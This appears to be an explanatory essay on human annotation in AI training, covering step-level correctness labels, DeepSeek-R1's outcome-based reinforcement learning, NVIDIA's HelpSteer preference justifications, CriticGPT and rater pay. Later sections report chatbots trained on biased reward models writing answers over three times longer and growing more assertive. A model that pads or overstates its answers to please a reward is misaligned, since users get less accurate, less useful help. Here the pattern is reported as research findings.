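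Under the strict instructions, a step was wrong if it followed from an earlier mistake, and it got no credit if it relied on a result the model hadn't justified. In the solution about 20!, the ten steps that factor 20! would be marked correct, and the last two, which use the wrong factors of 200,000, would be marked incorrect. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, similarly treats a later step as wrong if it relies on an earlier error, but counts a step as correct if it corrects or abandons the error. Its rule can therefore reward a model for recovering.

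In the default mode of the annotation tool described in Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the annotator clicks the first wrong step and the tool marks every earlier step correct. This saves time, but the data look the same whether the annotator checked those steps or skimmed them.

One reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding the first error in Hard2Verify's solutions. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker models marked nearly every step correct. GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first error and 85.8 at labeling every step.

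### Can people tell which steps matter to the model?

Judging whether a step is correct is different from judging whether the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps a model used, using reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote for 15 GSM8K problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. Participants saw four earlier sentences and had to pick the one that influenced the later sentence.

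The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, picked the correct sentence 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. They earned the equivalent of £11 an hour, plus £2 for scoring in the top half and another £3 for the top quarter. People who took longer over a question did no better on it, so higher bonuses probably wouldn't have helped much. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time.

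In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the options states that distance, but the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The problem also states the distance, so the model could still find it there after the researchers removed the option that repeats it.

This test measures influence on one later sentence rather than on the answer, and the problems were very easy for the models. The result doesn't undermine correctness labels, since whether a step is false doesn't depend on whether the model relied on it. But it is a good reason not to treat people's judgments of which steps were important as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

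### Training on answers instead of human reasoning

Many of these distortions would matter less if models could learn to reason without human examples. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in Nature, saying that human examples carry human biases and that a model trained to imitate them may not explore better ways of solving a problem.

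DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without any examples of reasoning. The model tried different approaches to mathematics and coding problems and got a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, adds that it also got a reward for using the right format. The model learned to check its work and change its approach.

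R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark, according to a press release from Nature Asia. The full DeepSeek-R1, whose training included more human guidance, scored 79.8%, so the added guidance improved accuracy very little.

A reward based on the answer doesn't depend on what a labeler can verify in 30 seconds, and it gives nobody a reason to fill in a template. It also costs much less than paying experts to read every step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for predicting whether a whole solution is correct. This training also makes the model better at judging single steps, the skill PRM800K's labels were meant to teach.

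This is a strong argument for problems whose answers software can check. It is weaker where a correct answer can hide bad reasoning, as in half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers. Somebody also has to supply the problems and answer keys, and an error in the key rewards a wrong answer. R1-Zero's starting model had already learned from a huge amount of text, much of it written by people, so human influence still shaped its reasoning.

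### What people still supply

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, the developers started DeepSeek-R1's training with thousands of examples in a conversational, "human-aligned" style (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025 preprint). People did not necessarily write every example, but somebody had to decide what good reasoning should look like. A later stage also rewarded answers that fit human preferences.

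People also grade proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Software can check a proof written in a formal language, but a person or a model has to grade one written in ordinary prose. Experts' judgments are the standard for testing models that grade proofs, as in Hard2Verify, and they depend on the grading rules. Hard2Verify's rules require graders to reject a claim that rests on an unjustified result. A grader who gives credit for sound work after a mistake will also accept steps that Hard2Verify counts as wrong.

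The grading form can also let experts report doubt, which many of the earlier annotation tasks did not allow. Graders who follow INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool* can mark the first mistake in a model's mathematics solution, say that they are unsure of a grade and explain why, or report that a solution is beyond their knowledge. According to the guide, graders can reasonably be unsure because a mistake is borderline, but not because they haven't read the whole solution.

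## Preference justifications and written critiques of model answers

Software can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't reliably judge which of two apology letters is better. For tasks like writing a letter, developers ask raters to choose the better of two answers from AI models. They use these choices to train a reward model, then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers also ask raters to explain each choice in writing.

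### NVIDIA's instructions to raters

NVIDIA has published two large collections of these reasons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the first. Scale AI hired three to five raters for each pair of answers. Raters scored each answer on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, then marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better, or rejected both. The form had no tie option because the researchers wanted raters to look closely at small differences.

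The researchers ranked the reasons for preferring an answer, putting adherence to the user's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Raters were to choose the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. But two of the four sample explanations reproduced in the paper favour an answer partly because it gives additional information. Workers in Parmar and colleagues' study followed examples closely, so these raters may have learned that extra material is a good reason to prefer an answer.

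Raters had little guidance on how to write the justification itself, and in 7.6% of justifications they didn't say which answer was better. In some of these, they wrote that the two were equally good, which the form didn't let them choose. The researchers discarded the full 7.6% because they wanted a format that software could read.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set stricter rules for the second collection, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions judged about 40,000 pairs. Scale AI's raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for coding. A second company, Translated, supplied fluent speakers for 13 other languages. Justifications had to be 10 to 50 words long and start with a fixed phrase, such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". Raters had to avoid first-person statements,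 vague remarks and lists, and could not use language models.

The average justification shrank from 483 characters to 215. The share containing a word about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", fell from 68% to 49%, probably because raters had less room. Raters also score both answers before they write, and the fixed opening makes them state their verdict first, so the rest of the justification defends a decision they have already made.

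### What happens to disagreement

In both collections, the researchers put preferences on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and kept the three closest ratings for each pair. They dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the researchers would drop the pair. They also left pairs out of training if the average rounded to zero.

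In HelpSteer2-Preference, these steps raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that gives large disagreements more weight. The higher figure reflects the filter as much as the raters. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues explain that a wide spread in scores suggests either that the task is very subjective or that some raters missed something important. The written reasons might help distinguish these cases, since a rater who noticed a factual error would probably mention it, but the filter uses only the scores.

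Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), keeps more of the disagreement. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose among four answers. Raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country, and gave reasons for 44% of the comparisons. They received training and attention tests, and people audited their reasons. One rater's explanation begins "I preferred" and says the answer was chosen "for its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". NVIDIA told its raters to avoid that kind of opening.

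The paper's main evidence about differences between people comes from their choices, not their reasons. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same countries, Zhang and colleagues offered answers that reflected opposing values, such as traditional and secular ones, and choices varied widely within every country. The reasons might reveal whether people picked the same answer on different grounds, but the survey can't.

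The answers being compared also limit the reasons raters can give. If someone tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" and all four answers are secular, a religious rater can explain why one is warmer than the others, but nothing prompts them to say that they wanted an answer about faith. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers at a time from each of 21 models, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share to 60%, and they used this method for the dataset.

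### Do the reasons improve a reward model?

Developers usually train reward models on the choices alone. The version that worked best in HelpSteer2-Preference also uses the strength of the preference, m, which runs from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better):

- loss = m × log(1 + e<sup>−(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)</sup>)

If the model scores the preferred answer one point below the other, the loss is 1.31 for a slight preference and 3.94 for a strong one. Training therefore penalizes mistakes about strong preferences more heavily, but it doesn't use anything the rater wrote.

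Wang and colleagues also trained models to write a justification and then name the better answer. Most raters had stated their verdict first, so the researchers moved the verdict to the end. As a result, text that defended a verdict looks like the reasoning that led to it.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs of answers. Chat-Hard pairs a good chat answer with a better one, and Reasoning covers mathematics and coding.

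| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better answer's number only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| The statement of preference, without the rest | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Full justifications, up to three per pair | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Full justifications, one per pair | 86.1 | 71.7 | 87.2 |
| A score for each answer (best version) | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |

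The fairest comparison is between the first and third rows, because the last model had a different design and also learned from the helpfulness ratings. Adding the justifications lowered overall accuracy by about two points. They seem to have helped on Chat-Hard, which most resembles the training data, and hurt on mathematics and coding. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns why people prefer an answer better by inferring the reasons than by imitating written justifications. They caution that they had only about 6,600 pairs and that the justifications were loosely written.

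With the HelpSteer3 data, the researchers instead had models write their own critiques and rewarded them for matching the raters' scores. Trained on all the data, such a model got 82.7% on another test, RM-Bench, compared with 78.5% for a conventional reward model. But it started from a model already trained to reason, and it got only 72.5% when it started from the same model as the conventional one. The training target included the raters' scores but not their written reasons.

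### Critics and editors with different incentives

A critique can also be an instruction for improving an answer. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators write 50 to 250 words about each answer, starting with a phrase such as "The response is mostly helpful". Other annotators then edited the answer to address the criticism.

The paper reproduces three critiques of an answer about "tourism marriage", which are 52, 59 and 56 words long, all just over the minimum. One calls the answer perfectly helpful. Another calls it mostly helpful and objects to an unnecessary bullet point. The remaining one also calls it "mostly helpful", but only lists what the answer covers. It meets the length and format rules without identifying any flaw that an editor could fix.

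Wang and colleagues trained one model to write critiques and another to edit answers. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, the original answers scored 85.0, answers edited without critiques 84.5, and answers edited with critiques 86.4. On the easier AlpacaEval, answers edited without critiques scored 67.4 and those edited with critiques 64.4. They conclude that critiques help with harder requests. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the margins of error on Arena Hard are about 1.5 points either way.

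Early in the project, many editors ignored the critiques and made the changes they thought best. The researchers looked into these disagreements and found that the critics were right more often than the editors. They blame the incentives, because an editor who acknowledged a serious problem had to fix it, while a critic could point it out without doing extra work. The bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, since deleting a weak passage is easier than writing a better one, whereas edits that followed the critiques lengthened answers by 33.

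The researchers had editors redo these tasks and used the bad edits as examples of what a model should not do. A model trained only to imitate good edits still returned about 30% of answers unchanged, perhaps because human editors keep most of the original words, so copying gets most of the words right. Further training that rewarded good edits stopped the copying.

Edits are easier to compare than explanations. The 2022 paper *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* reports that annotators' explanations of errors in summaries had a word-overlap score of 30.5 with one another, while their corrected summaries scored 71.8. Some of that gap is unavoidable because all the annotators were correcting the same text.

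### Putting the flaw in first

In ordinary critiques, nobody knows how many real flaws the critic missed. OpenAI's CriticGPT study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), avoided this problem by having contractors insert a bug into code and then describe it. The researchers could then check whether other reviewers found the known bug.

CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did. Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones. The human reviewers took a median of 50 minutes, but some lacked the specialist knowledge they needed. They were typical of the contractors who worked on ChatGPT, and the researchers don't claim that they represent the best people can do.

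This design also has incentive problems. Contractors paid per bug have a reason to insert obvious ones, such as a misspelled variable name, because they take little time to make and describe. Rewarding bugs that reviewers miss would encourage subtler ones, but it could also encourage contractors to insert things that are arguably not bugs, much as GPQA's bonus for questions that non-experts get wrong could reward a wrong answer key.

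Inserted bugs may also differ from natural ones. A contractor changes a few lines of code that otherwise works, while a programmer or a model may misunderstand the whole task. A reviewer who is good at spotting inserted bugs could still miss that kind of misunderstanding.

### Confident answers and respectable reasons

How an answer sounds can sway raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this with generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Raters preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments of errors. Their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The paper also found preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes models more assertive.

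Raters for the newer HelpSteer3-Preference dataset were instructed that length should rarely affect their choice, but the English answers they preferred were 9–19% longer than the ones they rejected. This isn't necessarily a bias, since longer answers may often be more complete. However, the reward model trained on these choices was biased toward longer answers. It preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer.

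A chatbot trained with that reward model wrote answers more than three times as long as before. When asked for a folk tune in text notation, it also explained the notation, recommended software and gave tips on composing. A second reward model was trained on the judgments of Translated's raters, whose preferred answers were only 4% longer than the rejected ones. It had much less of this bias, and the chatbot trained with it wrote answers of about the original length. The prompts, languages and hiring company all differed, so the cause is unclear.

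All of these raters had to justify their choices, so requiring a reason evidently doesn't remove the preference for longer answers. The requirement may still reduce that preference, but the study had no comparison group that chose without giving reasons.

The justifications alone can't show whether style influenced the raters. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a language model classified only 5.9% of the justifications as discussing style, such as how friendly or persuasive an answer was. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance. But people often don't know what influenced them, and these raters had a list of acceptable reasons, so a rater impressed by a confident tone could sincerely write that the answer was "more complete".

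Requiring a reason can deter raters from clicking at random, as the web-page excerpts seem to have done, but it may not help raters who work carefully and are still swayed by style. A better test would use pairs in which the more confident answer contains a known error, and ask only half of the raters for reasons. If giving reasons helps, that half should choose the accurate answer more often than the other raters.

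### Time and pay

In September 2025, The Guardian reported on time limits for people who rate Google's AI answers. The report is evidence about working conditions, but it did not measure how the limits affect raters' choices or justifications.

A tight time limit on the HelpSteer3 task could leave raters little time to check facts. An average conversation and its two answers come to about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which takes about four minutes to read. The rater must then write at least 110 words across two critiques and a justification, which might take another four minutes. If a requester allowed ten minutes, the rater would have two left to check facts and score both answers on five qualities. Checking facts is probably the easiest part to skip, because a rater can describe an answer's structure and level of detail without it.

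Pay also varies widely. NVIDIA's papers give no hourly rates, though they state that Translated's active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage. Meta's rates ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, while *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes a study that paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.01 per comparison. The workers had to weigh helpfulness against verbosity according to a "preference vector" of (0.7071, 0.7071). They would have had to make a choice every five seconds to earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.
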